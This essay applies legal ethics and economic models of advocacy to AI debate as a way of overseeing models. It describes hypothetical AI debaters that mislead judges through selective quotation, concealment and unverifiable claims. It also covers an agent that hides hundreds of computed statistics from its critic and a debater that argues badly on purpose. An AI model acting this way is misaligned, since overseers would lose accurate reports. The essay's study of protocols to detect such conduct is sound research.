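Freedman believes that the adversary system finds the truth better than any existing alternative. But as Collett (1991) explains in *Understanding Freedman's Ethics*, he treats truth-finding as a secondary goal that sometimes gives way to the client's dignity. Most controversially, he would allow a lawyer to question a criminal defendant in the normal way even when the lawyer knows the testimony is false, but he does not extend this permission to civil lawsuits. Collett complains that Freedman barely explains how defending a large corporation affirms anyone's dignity.

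This argument fits AI debaters even worse than it fits corporations. A debater defending answer B has no liberty to lose and no frightened client, and it may have been assigned that answer by a coin flip. Even if a debate concerned a real person's freedom, that person's rights would not entitle a debater to mislead the judge in favor of whichever answer it was assigned.

Courts already treat advocates differently when there is no private client. The encyclopedia article *Adversary System* notes that a public prosecutor's responsibilities limit how partisan she may be, although she argues for one side like any other trial lawyer. Alschuler proposes placing the main duty to tell the truth on the litigant, who can usually speak without betraying a confidence or dividing a loyalty, and deriving the lawyer's duty from it. An AI debater is in the litigant's position, with no confidence to betray,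 but it still has a lawyer's reasons to keep arguing its side before an undecided judge.

### Paying someone to look for both sides

Fuller and Randall relied on the judge's psychology. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) reached a similar conclusion from the incentives of the people who gather the evidence. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the core of Dewatripont and Tirole's model in *Sequential Advocacy*. A decision maker must choose A, choose B, or keep the status quo. Good evidence may exist for A, for B, for both or for neither. Searching for one side's evidence costs the searcher K and succeeds with probability x. If only one side's evidence turns up, that side wins. If both turn up, they cancel out, and the decision maker keeps the status quo, as when nothing turns up.

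The decision maker wants someone to look for evidence on both sides but can't write a contract that pays for effort or evidence, because an outsider couldn't verify either. Pay can therefore depend only on the decision.

Suppose two advocates each look for one side's evidence, and each receives w if her side wins. She wins when she finds something and her opponent doesn't, which has probability x(1 − x). She will search if

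w · x(1 − x) ≥ K.

Now suppose one investigator is responsible for both sides and receives w whenever either side wins. Searching both sides gives a decisive result with probability 2x(1 − x) and costs 2K. Searching only one gives a decisive result with probability x and costs K. For the investigator to prefer the full search, 2x(1 − x)w − 2K must be at least xw − K, which simplifies to

w · x(1 − 2x) ≥ K.

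Suppose a search costs $1,000 and succeeds 40 percent of the time. Each advocate needs a prize of about $4,167 and wins it 24 percent of the time, so the two together cost $2,000 on average, which exactly covers their searches. The single investigator, who must do both searches, needs a prize of $12,500 and wins it 48 percent of the time, for an average of $6,000. The prize must be this large because the second search raises the chance of a decisive result only from 40 to 48 percent, since much of what it finds cancels what the first search found. If each search succeeds half the time or more, the second one does not raise that chance at all, and no prize is large enough to motivate it. Paying for an undecided outcome doesn't help either, because the investigator could then collect by doing nothing.

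A language model rewarded for answers that people accept is in much the same position as the single investigator. Once it has found a convincing case for one answer, it has little incentive to look for the case against it. A second debater assigned the other answer does have an incentive to look for that case.

In this version of the model, nobody can forge or conceal evidence. The advocates are partisan only in what they look for, and they disclose whatever they find. So the model supports giving debaters fixed sides to investigate, but it provides no reason to let them conceal what they find.

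Beniers and colleagues then add a second period, which shows what it costs to keep an advocate searching. Suppose that evidence for a side exists with probability 0.8 and that each search finds existing evidence half the time, so a first search again succeeds 40 percent of the time. If your opponent finds evidence in the first period and you don't, you can no longer win, but you can still get a draw by finding evidence in the second. If only a win pays, you will stop searching, so the decision maker must pay for draws as well.

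The chance of success has also fallen by then, from 40 to about 33 percent, because a failed search makes it more likely that there is nothing to find. A search still costs $1,000, so the prize has to be $3,000 for a draw and $6,000 for a win. Each advocate then makes an average profit of $1,400, partly because she sometimes gets the prize for a draw even when she has found nothing.

An advocate who is losing keeps arguing only if a partial recovery is worth something to her. A win-or-lose reward gives her no reason to continue once she can't win. A reward that rises with the judge's final probability for her side, like the one Michael and colleagues gave their debaters, does. But it rewards misleading recoveries as well as useful ones, so the assumption that nobody conceals evidence becomes important.

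Beniers and colleagues also find that the profit disappears if the advocates take turns, each searching for one period. The decision maker can then set the second advocate's pay after seeing what the first has found, offering her $2,500 for a draw if the first found evidence, or for a win if not. A critic that responds to another model's proposal also goes second. Taking turns makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

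How much this matters depends on the judge's discretion. Palumbo (2000), in *Decision Rules and Optimal Delegation of Information Acquisition*, argues that a decision maker with wide discretion should let the interested parties gather the information. Debate judges have about as much discretion as possible, since they can usually give whatever verdict they find convincing.

### What a judge can learn from silence

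In a second family of models, the parties already have the evidence and choose what to show. Suppose a manufacturer has a test report that scores its machine 1, 2, 3 or 4, with each score equally likely. The manufacturer wants the judge to estimate a high score, and it can withhold the report but can't forge one.

If the judge assumes that a silent manufacturer has the average score of 2.5, manufacturers with a 3 or a 4 will show their reports. Silence then means a 1 or a 2, so a skeptical judge should estimate 1.5. At that estimate, a manufacturer with a 2 does better by showing its report. Only manufacturers with a 1 stay silent, so the judge can infer a 1 from silence. Economists call this unraveling. The judge learns everything from one self-interested party, without needing an opponent. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that competition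 may be unnecessary when the judge is sophisticated and well informed about the parties and their interests.

The reasoning fails if the judge cannot verify reports. A manufacturer with a score of 1 can then announce a 4, so the judge learns nothing from the announcement and has no reason to think worse of a manufacturer that stays silent. In a debate over a hidden story, verified quotations are like the test report, but a debater's account of what they mean is often a claim the judge cannot verify.

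It also breaks down, less completely, if the manufacturer may have no report. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, give the estimate that a judge should form after silence. Let p be the probability that the party has evidence and F the probability that its evidence, if it has any, is bad enough to hide. The estimate is a weighted average:

(1 − p)/(1 − p + pF) × the judge's prior estimate + pF/(1 − p + pF) × the average of what the party would hide.

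If half of all manufacturers have a report, those with a 1 or a 2 hide theirs, and the judge's best estimate for a silent manufacturer is about 2.17. A manufacturer with a 2 therefore benefits from keeping quiet. If nine in ten have a report, the estimate falls to about 1.46, and only those with a 1 hide theirs. A debater's silence about a passage likewise reveals more when the judge knows that the debater has read the whole story, but it reveals little if the judge doesn't suspect that such a passage exists. The consultant on *The Cool War* could omit the planted invoice because the judge didn't know there was one.

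An opponent helps when the judge doesn't draw these inferences. Gentzkow and Kamenica state a condition from Milgrom and Roberts under which all the information is revealed, which is that whatever the truth is, somebody wants the judge to know it. Two debaters who defend opposite answers and have both read the story come close to meeting this condition, since a passage that hurts one usually helps the other. This supports holding debaters firmly to their assigned sides. If both drifted toward the answer the judge favored, neither would want the judge to see the evidence against it. The condition gives no reason to let a debater deny a verified fact, but it gives some reason to tolerate one who merely leaves an unfavorable fact for the opponent to raise.

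Hyun Song Shin's 1998 paper *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* compares the two legal systems using what an arbitrator can infer from a party's silence. Shin found that an arbitrator does better by hearing two opposed parties than by investigating alone, even if the arbitrator would on average be as well informed as the parties. The advantage comes from the arbitrator's ability to choose which party bears the burden of proof.

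For example, suppose a machine is equally likely to be good or bad. The seller knows which with probability 80 percent and the buyer with probability 40 percent. Each can prove what it knows but reveals only what helps its own case. Both are silent 20 percent of the time if the machine is good, because the seller doesn't know, and 60 percent of the time if it is bad, because the buyer doesn't know. So when both are silent, the arbitrator should rule against the seller. The arbitrator will then be wrong only when the machine is good and the seller couldn't prove it, which happens in 10 percent of all cases. An arbitrator who investigated alone and learned the truth 60 percent of the time, the average for the two parties, would have to guess in the other 40 percent of cases and would be wrong in half of those, or 20 percent of all cases.

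The gain in this example depends on the seller knowing more than the buyer. If each knew the truth 60 percent of the time, silence would not favor either side, and the arbitrator would again be wrong in 20 percent of cases. Two copies of the same AI model with the same documents are equally well informed, so a judge learns less from which of them fails to produce proof. The judge can still place the burden of proof on one side if one claim, if true, would be easier to prove than the other.

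Kartik and colleagues say their results qualify arguments like Shin's. In their model, the two parties may hold different evidence. If disclosing evidence takes no money or effort, an opponent doesn't change what a party discloses. If it does, an opponent makes each party disclose less, and the judge can end up worse off with two opposed parties than with one. A party that withholds a mildly helpful fact to save money or effort leaves the judge with too low an opinion of its side. But it expects the opponent's evidence to move the judge, on average, toward the party's own belief, so withholding the fact hurts it less. If concealing evidence is what hurts a party, for example because the judge punishes omissions that come to light, the effect reverses, and each party discloses more when the other does.

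Debate designers have some influence over whether debaters disclose or conceal evidence. A tight word limit discourages disclosure, since every quotation leaves less room for argument. A penalty for omitting important evidence gives even a debater who keeps defending its assigned position a reason to be candid.

The advocate's own opinions also matter. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. The greater the disagreement, the harder the adviser works to find information, partly to persuade the decision maker and partly because reporting nothing would look suspicious. But she also reveals less of what she finds. If training a debater to identify with its assigned answer has a similar effect, the debater would search harder but disclose less, and the judge would depend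 more on the opponent to supply what it left out.

### When the same model argues both sides

Michael and colleagues compared AI debate with litigation. They first considered an inquisitorial system and found that it would not solve their problem. Developers would have to train an AI to seek the truth directly as a neutral magistrate, and if they knew how to do that, they wouldn't need the debate.

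Critics have several complaints about trials. The better lawyer may win with tricks. American prosecutors usually have more money than the defense, as well as help from the police and forensic laboratories. Lawyers keep evidence secret so they can ambush each other with it. Trials are so long and expensive that many defendants accept a plea bargain instead, sometimes against their own interests. Each side also presents a version of the facts that is hostile to the other.

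Michael and colleagues suggest that developers can reduce differences in skill and access to information by having one model argue both sides. This also removes one reason for stubbornness. A public defender facing a much richer opponent may feel that she can't concede a single point, but a debater facing its own copy has no such disadvantage. One assigned answer may still be easier to defend than the other, though.

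Ambush is harder when both debaters have the same documents. A debater can still save a misleading point for its last turn, and a judge who changes sides and ends the debate at once will never hear the reply. Michael and colleagues recommend making the judge wait another round so that the debater who has just lost the judge's support can answer. Long debates are also much cheaper with AI than with lawyers, so there is less pressure to settle early, although a human judge's time costs as much as before.

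When the same model argues both sides, the judge still gets two hostile versions of the facts. Verified quotations address part of Frank's complaint, because a text, unlike a witness, can't be coached or intimidated, but a debater can still quote selectively and misdescribe the surrounding text. The opponent has to notice this, and a copy of the same model may share the misunderstanding. Michael and colleagues leave open whether weighing two hostile accounts leads to the truth as debaters become more skilled. They also cite Frank's earlier argument that judges reason partly from the result they want, a problem that matching the debaters does not address.

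## What does an advocate owe the court?

Lawyers' codes of conduct allow an advocate to argue for a side she does not believe in, but limit how she may do it. Most American states base their codes on the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of Professional Conduct.

Rule 3.1 is easy to satisfy. A lawyer needs a non-frivolous "basis in law and fact" for a claim or defense, according to the text reproduced in the University of Houston Law Center's *Advocate Model Rule 3.1*. *The Ethical Prohibition Against Pursuing Frivolous Claims and Lawyers' Duty to Investigate* notes that the rule's text does not require claims to have merit, even though its title refers to "meritorious" claims. A lawyer may file a case before fully substantiating the facts. A criminal defense lawyer may make the prosecution prove every element of the crime even if she has no other answer to the charge.

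Rule 3.3, on candor, is stricter. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's version, *§ 3-503.3. Candor toward the tribunal*, a lawyer must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to the court, and she must correct any material one she has already made. She must not offer evidence she knows is false. If she later learns that evidence she offered was false, she must first press her client to correct it and, if nothing else works, tell the court, even if that means revealing a confidence. She must also disclose any controlling legal authority directly against her client if the other side has missed it.

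That last duty covers law but not facts. According to the comments, legal argument is a discussion about which legal premises apply to the case, so the court needs the authorities no matter whom they favor. A lawyer generally doesn't have to mention a witness who could lose her client the case, although under the comments silence sometimes amounts to misrepresentation.

The American Bar Association's *Rule 3.4* (2019) forbids vouching. At trial, a lawyer may not claim personal knowledge of disputed facts or give her own opinion about who is telling the truth or whether the accused is guilty. She can argue that the evidence shows the light was green, but she can't add that she believes her client. If lawyers could vouch, a jury might take a lawyer's failure to do so as an admission that she doubts her client.

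TDCAA's *Rule 3.8*, the Texas prosecutors' association's copy of the ABA rule, also requires prosecutors to give the defense all the evidence they know of that tends to negate guilt or mitigate the offense. The comment on the rule describes a prosecutor as "a minister of justice and not simply" an advocate. She can still argue for conviction after handing over a damaging document.

### The English advocate and the confession

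The Bar Standards Board's *Part 2* is the code of conduct for barristers, the specialist courtroom advocates of England and Wales. A barrister's duty to the court overrides the duty to the client. Like American lawyers, barristers must tell the court about law that hurts their case, and may not give a personal opinion on the case unless the court or the law requires it. They must not mislead the court "knowingly or recklessly", and recklessness includes not caring whether a statement is true. Barristers who mislead the court by accident are also considered to have misled it knowingly if they later realize it and say nothing.

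The English code protects secrets more than the Model Rules do. If the court will be misled unless the barrister reveals something confidential, and the client refuses permission, the barrister must withdraw from the case without revealing it. The Bar Council's *Disclosure of unhelpful material* (2017) likewise interprets one court practice direction as not ordinarily requiring barristers to go against a client's instructions by disclosing evidence.

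The code covers the case of a client who confesses to his barrister and then pleads not guilty. The barrister may challenge the reliability of the prosecution's witnesses and tell the jury that the prosecution has not made them sure of guilt. But she may not offer a story she knows to be false, whether by suggesting that the client is innocent, blaming someone else or putting forward an alibi.

If the debater defending answer B on *The Cool War* knew that A was right, the same line would let it say that a particular quotation doesn't prove Pashkov framed the Cubans, but not that nobody framed them. This protects a debate judge less than it protects a jury. An acquittal means only that the prosecution has not proved guilt, whereas a judge who must choose between A and B counts doubt about A as support for B. A debater could therefore lead the judge to the wrong answer without saying anything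 false. Letting the judge find that neither side has proved its case would reduce the problem.

### The client who intends to lie

In 1966 the law professor Monroe Freedman asked what he called the three hardest questions for a criminal defense lawyer. May she discredit a witness she knows is telling the truth? May she put a client on the stand knowing he will lie? May she give legal advice that might tempt him to lie? He answered yes to all three. Freedman (2008), in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury*, recalls that he faced disbarment proceedings over these opinions and that the charges were dismissed after four months of hearings and deliberations.

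In Freedman's argument about perjury, a defense lawyer has to find out everything her client knows, keep it confidential and be candid with the court. She can't do all three if the client tells her he plans to lie. If she has to report him, future clients will tell their lawyers less. According to the legal scholar Gillers, Freedman would have the lawyer present the false testimony in the usual way only if she cannot get the court's permission to withdraw.

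In Freedman's example of the truthful witness, an innocent man accused of robbery tells his lawyer that he was near the scene a few minutes beforehand, walking away. One witness wrongly identifies him as the robber. Another, a nervous elderly woman who wears glasses, truthfully says that she saw him nearby. The client has a criminal record, so the lawyer doesn't want to put him on the stand to explain. If the lawyer makes the woman look confused, the jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, but only because it disbelieves her true testimony.

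A debater with the right answer can also face true but misleading evidence, such as Pashkov's remark about favoring any disturbance close to the United States. But it has no client to keep from testifying, so it can explain the remark instead of trying to make the judge doubt that Pashkov said it.

The best-known case about a client who intends to lie is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nix v. Whiteside* (1986). Emmanual Whiteside stabbed Calvin Love to death in Iowa in 1977. He told his lawyer, Gary Robinson, that he had not seen a gun but was convinced Love had one. Robinson advised him that he could claim self-defense if he reasonably believed Love had a gun, even if there was none. About a week before trial, Whiteside said for the first time that he had seen "something metallic" in Love's hand. When his lawyers asked about the change, he answered, "If I don't say I saw a gun, I'm dead."

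Robinson told Whiteside that this would be perjury and that he would inform the court and try to withdraw if Whiteside went ahead. Whiteside then testified that he "knew" Love had a gun and admitted under cross-examination that he had not seen it. The jury convicted him of second-degree murder. He argued that Robinson's threat had deprived him of his constitutional right to effective counsel.

All nine justices ruled against him. Five joined an opinion holding that the right to counsel does not include a right to a lawyer who will help with perjury. The other four said only that losing the chance to lie had not made his trial unfair. One of them, Justice Brennan, called the majority's account of legal ethics "pure discourse without force of law", because the states set those rules.

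Robinson kept arguing that Love might have been armed. In his words, "we tried to create a gun". He brought out evidence that people had seen Love with a sawed-off shotgun on other occasions, that the police search may have been careless, and that Love's family had removed his belongings soon afterwards. Robinson roughly combined candor with persistence, refusing to offer the false fact but pressing for the inference it would have supported.

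He could do this under either country's rules because he did not know that Love was unarmed. If he had known, the English code would probably have stopped him, because he would have been building a positive case he knew to be false. The American rule is less clear, since it bans false evidence and every item he used might still have been true. People who would allow such a defense argue that the state has to prove its case, and that a jury can hardly see the gaps unless someone suggests another explanation. Critics reply that this deceives the jury as much as a lie would. The argument for allowing it depends on the burden of proof in criminal trials, so it has little force in a debate where each answer starts at 50 percent.

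Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may present evidence that she only suspects is false, and should resolve doubts in her client's favor, but she can't ignore an obvious falsehood. In *Nix*, Justice Stevens pointed out that an honest witness may remember new details after thinking about an event. Whiteside's first written statement had described Love pulling a pistol from under a pillow, although the trial judge accepted Robinson's account that Whiteside had not prepared the statement alone. Justice Blackmun contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a lawyer told the judge that she believed her client would lie, and threatened to withdraw. The client never testified, and an appeals court later found no evidence that he had intended to lie.

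An AI debater that abandons its side on a mistaken suspicion would do the same kind of damage.

Some jurisdictions make exceptions to the duty of candor. Maryland's rule, *Md. R. Att'y 19-303.3* (2016), lets a defense lawyer stay silent about a client's perjury if she reasonably believes that disclosure would jeopardize the client's constitutional rights. Under the D.C. Bar's *Rule 3.3*, a lawyer doesn't have to correct her own false statement if doing so would reveal a protected confidence. Both exceptions protect the client, so neither gives an AI debater a reason to be less candid.

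### When there is no opponent

Lawyers sometimes appear before a judge without the other side present. A company might, for example, ask for a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure, to bar a former employee from using its files until a full hearing. In these *ex parte* proceedings, Rule 3.3(d) requires the lawyer to tell the judge every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". If a contract seems to let the employee keep the files, the company's lawyer may still ask for the order, but she has to tell the judge about the contract.

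*Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge in an ex parte hearing depends wholly on the lawyer for the facts. In an ordinary trial, the lawyer can leave the other side to present its own facts. The preamble in the American Bar Association's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers* likewise says that a lawyer can be a zealous advocate and assume that justice is being done "when an opposing party is well represented".

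Consultancy is an *ex parte* proceeding, because the judge hears from only one side. The human consultant on *The Cool War* left out the planted invoice. In a debate between two able opponents, that would have been ordinary partisanship. With only one side heard, Rule 3.3(d) would have required the consultant to read out the line about the invoice, though they could still have argued that Pashkov mainly wanted to cause trouble for the Americans.

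If an experiment lets the consultant hide facts, it compares debate with a procedure that an American court would not allow. Michael and colleagues intended this, since they chose consultancy as a worst case. But to find out whether a developer needs a second AI at all, researchers should also compare debate with a consultant who must disclose those facts. Debate would probably have a smaller advantage in that comparison.

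Holding the consultant to that duty would also be difficult, because nobody is there to notice an omission. Courts have a partial solution. A restraining order granted in one party's absence is temporary, and that party can tell the judge at a later hearing what the lawyer left out. Developers could do something similar by reopening a random share of consultancies with an opponent and penalizing the consultant for any important omission the opponent finds.

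An opponent may attend a hearing and still be unable to help the judge. The Legal Ethics Project, a question-and-answer series for lawyers, describes a lawyer who gives notice of an urgent hearing, but the defendant sends an attorney who knows nothing about the case yet. Rule 3.3(d) refers only to *ex parte* proceedings, and this opponent is present, but the judge depends on the first lawyer almost as much as if nobody had come. English guidance addresses a similar problem by making it particularly important for barristers to raise adverse law when the opponent has no lawyer.

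How much candor a protocol requires should therefore depend on how capable the opponent is and what it can see. Two copies of a model that can both read the story can each leave the other to bring up unfavorable passages. A weak critic reviewing a stronger model's answer is more like the unprepared attorney. And if an AI agent runs a research project but its critic sees only the final report, even a capable critic can't know that the agent computed three hundred subgroup statistics and reported one.

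That agent is much like a prosecutor who holds the police file. Rule 3.8(d) is a reason to give the agent's full log to the critic. The critic can pick out what matters, so the judge doesn't have to read it all.

### Turning the duties into debate rules

Julian Michael responded to the worry about manipulation by saying that the judge should enforce rules of engagement. Lawyers' codes are an obvious place to look for such rules, but writers on debate have made little direct use of them. The closest work is the forum post on debate and evidence law, which mainly governs what a court may hear, not how its lawyers must behave. Verified quotations are the only measure tried in the experiments described so far, so claims about how well the others would work rest on reasoning alone.

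Forged evidence is the easiest breach to prevent, because software can mark the quotations that match the text. To limit selective quoting, the software could also show the judge a few lines on either side of every quotation, though the judge would then have more to read.

A ban on vouching is also easy to enforce, because the wording itself shows the violation. A judge may defer to a model that says it is certain, or that it has read the whole story and found nothing to support the other side. Software could remove such sentences before the judge sees them. Without the ban, a debater that knows it has the wrong answer must either lie about its confidence or reveal its doubt by staying silent. The ban would need an exception for prover-estimator debate, which scores the probabilities that one side states.

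A false statement outside quotation marks is harder to catch, because only the opponent can check it against the story. It would help to have a rule that factual claims don't count without a supporting quotation. The rule doesn't work for claims that something is missing, because no quotation can prove that a story never mentions an invoice.

Exposing a lie can lead the judge to the wrong answer. In one of Michael and colleagues' debates, the debater defending the right answer was caught lying and lost. Courts can avoid this by disciplining the lawyer without deciding the case against her client. A debate protocol could similarly deduct points from the debater for lying and ask the judge to decide the question on the remaining evidence, though the judge may find it hard to set the lie aside.

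If the check for lies is unreliable, a heavy penalty mostly teaches debaters to say less. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point and that a certain lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, even allowing for the risk of exposure. If the protocol confirms only one such lie in ten, the penalty must be more than 2 points to make lying unprofitable. If it also wrongly flags 2 percent of true statements, an honest debater who makes ten statements can expect to lose at least 0.4 points, twice what the liar stood to gain before the penalty.

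The penalty also gives opponents a reason to make accusations. The ABA warns in its note on the scope of its rules that opposing parties can misuse them as "procedural weapons". If a successful accusation earns points and a failed one loses none, debaters will accuse each other constantly, so failed accusations need a penalty too. Accusations made too late to answer are simpler to handle, because a debate protocol can give the accused debater another turn whenever the opponent makes a new accusation. Barristers follow a similar rule. They may not make a serious allegation against a witness they had the chance to cross-examine unless they gave that witness a chance to answer it.

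A duty to correct errors is compatible with commitment if a correction only withdraws a claim and does not let the debater substitute another. Suppose Alice is counting primes and says that she misspoke after Bob has chosen a half. If she could replace her count, she would take away his winning move. She may admit that the count was wrong, but then she loses. In a debate about a story, withdrawing a detail need not settle the whole question. It should still be penalized less than an error the opponent exposes, because otherwise the debater will wait to see whether the opponent notices.

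The rule against frivolous claims does not suit AI debate well. A lawyer can decline a hopeless case, but a debater cannot decline an assigned answer, and a judge who could reliably recognize a frivolous argument would have less need for a debate. A protocol can instead penalize arguments that fail, which would discourage the poor objections that the OpenAI team noticed. Suppose a win earns 1 point, a failed objection loses 0.2, and the objection decides the debate. A debater with a 10 percent chance of winning without the objection would then gain from raising it only if its chance of success were above 25 percent.

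That leaves required disclosure. A story that both debaters have read is more like a law library than a client's secrets, since both can consult it, so the rule on adverse authority fits surprisingly well. Under it, a debater must quote any passage that goes directly against its answer if the opponent hasn't done so by the final round. Another model with access to the story could then look for passages that both sides omitted. It might miss some whose importance isn't obvious, such as the line about the invoice, which means little until someone connects it with the arrests.

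### Nobody can see what the debater knows

Most of the American duties apply only to what a lawyer knows. Courts infer that knowledge from the circumstances, and experimenters can sometimes do the same. If a debater has the whole story in front of it and denies that the Cubans end up under arrest, it is probably lying. But if it denies that Pashkov framed them, it may have misread the story, and experimenters can't tell from the denial alone whether it misread or lied.

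The problem is worse without a shared text. A debater may rely on something it learned in training, or on a calculation that only it has performed. Nobody can then compare what it disclosed with what it knew. Penalizing discovered omissions doesn't solve this, because it misses the facts that only the debater had. Rewarding disclosure in general may just produce a long list of trivial admissions.

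The legal profession relies heavily on advocates' goodwill to uphold these duties. The ABA expects lawyers to comply first because they understand and voluntarily accept the rules, then because of peer and public opinion, and last because of disciplinary proceedings. *Professional Conduct*, an English text, quotes a description of the barrister's obligations as "a code of honour". A developer who uses debate because nobody can check the model's honesty directly can't assume the model is honest.

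One alternative is to penalize every false statement, whether or not the debater knew it was false. That works in experiments with an answer key, but in real use someone would first have to establish which statements were false, which is what the debate was supposed to do.

Another approach is to ask whether the debater checked. English barristers answer for recklessness as well as deliberate deception, and under the comments on Rule 3.3 a lawyer who asserts something on her own knowledge must know it to be true or believe it after a "reasonably diligent inquiry". Developers can often test for diligence without knowing what a model believes, by logging which documents it opens and what it searches for. A debater that says the story never mentions an invoice, without having searched for one, has broken the rule even if it is right. One that searched, found a mention and kept quiet would pass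 this test, but an opponent with access to the log could expose it. Neither measure catches a debater that has the whole story in its context and never needs to search.

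## Can a role justify arguing for what one believes is false?

A lawyer can follow every rule on candor and still urge a jury to believe something she thinks is untrue. Philosophers and law professors have argued since the 1970s about whether her job makes this acceptable. Those who think it does usually defend the "standard conception" of the lawyer's role. *A Defence of the Standard Conception of Adversary Advocacy* (Sutherland, 2016) takes the conception's three principles from the legal ethicist Bradley Wendel. Partisanship means that the lawyer advances her client's interests within the law. Neutrality means that she doesn't consider the morality of the client's cause, or of the lawful steps she takes for it. Non-accountability means that if she follows both principles, nobody, including herself, should regard her as a moral wrongdoer.

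Non-accountability is the controversial principle because it depends on role morality, the view that a social role can permit or require acts that would otherwise be wrong. Instructing an AI debater to defend answer B makes it partisan and neutral. Blaming a model may make no sense, but its developers still have to decide whether to train it to argue this way, and they can't settle that by saying arguing is its job.

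Some of the harm that lawyers cause comes from the law itself. In a 1957 American case, a man who had become well off avoided repaying an old loan to a now destitute lender because the claim came too late. Sutherland blames the law governing old debts for that result, not the lawyer. He concentrates on withholding facts and making arguments one doesn't believe, which are harder to defend because the lawyer herself decides what the court hears.

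### The amoral lawyer and the special friend

Richard Wasserstrom began the modern debate in *Lawyers as Professionals* (1975). He used the term "role-differentiated behavior" to describe cases where a role lets someone ignore considerations that would otherwise count. For example, few people object when parents favor their own children. But a lawyer will also help a client disinherit her children for opposing the Vietnam War, and will treat the client's reasons as irrelevant to the job. Wasserstrom thought this made lawyers "at best systematically amoral" toward everyone except their clients.

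He also set out the main reply, which is that if lawyers helped only people whose aims they approved of, lawyers rather than legislatures would decide what everyone else may do. This reply does little to justify an AI debater arguing for B, because the debater's refusal would only leave the judge without a case for B, and would not stop anyone from doing something the law allows, such as making a will.

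In *The Lawyer as Friend* (1976), Charles Fried argued that we may all give our friends more care than we give strangers, and that a lawyer is a "special-purpose friend" who helps her client deal with the legal system. Critics objected that people don't usually hire their friends, and that friendship doesn't excuse wronging somebody else. Fried partly agreed with the second point. He thought friendship excused harm that the legal system does through a lawyer, but not wrongs that she commits personally, such as lying or abusing a witness.

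### A prosecutor who tried to lose

Gerald Postema was more concerned with how the role affects the lawyer. In *Moral Responsibility in Professional Ethics* (1980), he argued that lawyers who separate their professional and private selves stop using the moral judgment they need when the rules give no answer. He proposed that a lawyer's duties should expand or contract in each case according to the institution's purposes. But a client can't rely on a lawyer whose duties depend on how she interprets those purposes.

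William Simon went further in *The Practice of Justice* (1998), arguing that lawyers should do whatever seems likely to promote justice in the particular case, much as judges exercise discretion. Wendel replied in *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) that citizens disagree deeply about justice, and that the law lets them live together anyway. On his view, a lawyer should pursue what the law entitles her client to, and shouldn't substitute her own view of what justice requires.

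They applied their opposing views to the case of Daniel Bibb, a Manhattan prosecutor who spent two years reinvestigating a murder and concluded that the two men convicted of it were innocent. His superiors told him to defend the convictions at a hearing. He appeared, but he helped the defense with its witnesses and strategy, and later said that he had tried to lose. The philosopher David Luban defended Bibb's conduct. Wendel objected that Bibb's superiors had the public responsibility for the decision, had presumably considered all the evidence he knew about, and had found good reason to think the men guilty. Simon (2015) agrees with Wendel that institutional structure matters, and that lawyers don't routinely have the right or the duty to act on their own views.

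Bibb's method would be especially harmful in an AI debate. A judge who assumes that a capable debater has tried its best will treat a weak case for B as evidence against B. If the debater wrongly believes B is false and argues badly on purpose, the judge will reject the right answer without knowing that the debater held back. A debater that openly refuses to continue at least tells the judge that one side has gone unargued.

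Open refusal has its own drawback when both debaters are copies of one model. Suppose the model believes the right answer 85 percent of the time, and each copy drops its case whenever it thinks its side is wrong. The judge then accepts the only answer still being defended, which is the one the model believes, and so is right 85 percent of the time. In the other 15 percent of cases, nobody argues against the mistake. To do better than this, a full debate has to make the judge right more than 85 percent of the time.

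Wendel's reason for deference applies less well to debate than this arithmetic does, because a debate protocol is written by a developer and doesn't settle a disagreement among citizens. A debater should defer to the protocol only if judges do better when debaters defer.

### Are advocates liars?

The political philosopher Arthur Applbaum doubts that roles can excuse much. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) writes that institutions "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" for acts that morality would otherwise prohibit. He imagines a country called Badland, where people cheat and poison one another for their own gain. In neighboring Roland, people commit the same frauds and cause the same pollution, but everyone acts as a trustee for somebody else and is proud of doing their duty. Applbaum argues that acting on someone else's behalf doesn't make the harm acceptable.

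In *Are Lawyers Liars?* (1998), Applbaum argues that a lawyer who tries to make people believe what she believes is false is doing so even if her profession calls it zealous advocacy rather than lying. Some readers objected that the profession's rules already prohibit dishonesty. He answers that the rules prohibit only a narrower set of acts that they call dishonesty. For example, they let a negotiator misstate how much her client would accept, because by convention nobody takes such statements as fact. He concludes that lawyers who aren't liars by the profession's definition might still be liars in the ordinary sense.

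In *The Wellsprings of Legal Ethics*, the first chapter of his *A Modern Legal Ethics* (2008), Daniel Markovits similarly argues that any adversary system, however moderate, obliges lawyers to lie and cheat. He accepts that most lawyers are not fanatics and that many rules restrain them, but he argues that the rules can limit these vices but can't remove them. A lawyer who owed her loyalty to whatever was just would have to judge the case before arguing it, and would no longer be an advocate. Markovits nevertheless finds a distinctive virtue in the job, which he calls fidelity to the client.

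Sutherland accepts that lawyers must conceal facts and argue insincerely, but denies that this is immoral. He argues that courts look for proof and value truth only as a means to other ends. In his view, insincere argument helps make the legal system legitimate and upholds the client's dignity. This is a serious answer to Markovits, but AI debaters can't use it, because finding the truth is the whole purpose of a debate. Sutherland also complains that writers on the standard conception concentrate on the lawyer's relationship with her client and neglect her relationship with the judge. This point is more useful here, because an AI debater has only the relationship with the judge.

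### Luban's chain, applied to a debater

In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), Luban asked when a lawyer's role excuses her conduct. He called the claim that the system requires her conduct the "adversary system excuse". For the excuse to hold, the institution must be worth having, the institution must need the role, the role must carry the duty, and the duty must require the act. Luban thinks a role can sometimes meet all four conditions. For example, a relief worker might keep quiet about a local strongman's crimes because the strongman controls the trucks that carry food to starving people.

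He thinks the chain of justification is much weaker for lawyers. The adversary system protects people accused by the state, which justifies a very partisan defense in criminal cases. In other cases, its only justification is that it is no worse than the alternatives and replacing it would be disruptive. He argues that this is too weak to excuse serious wrongs.

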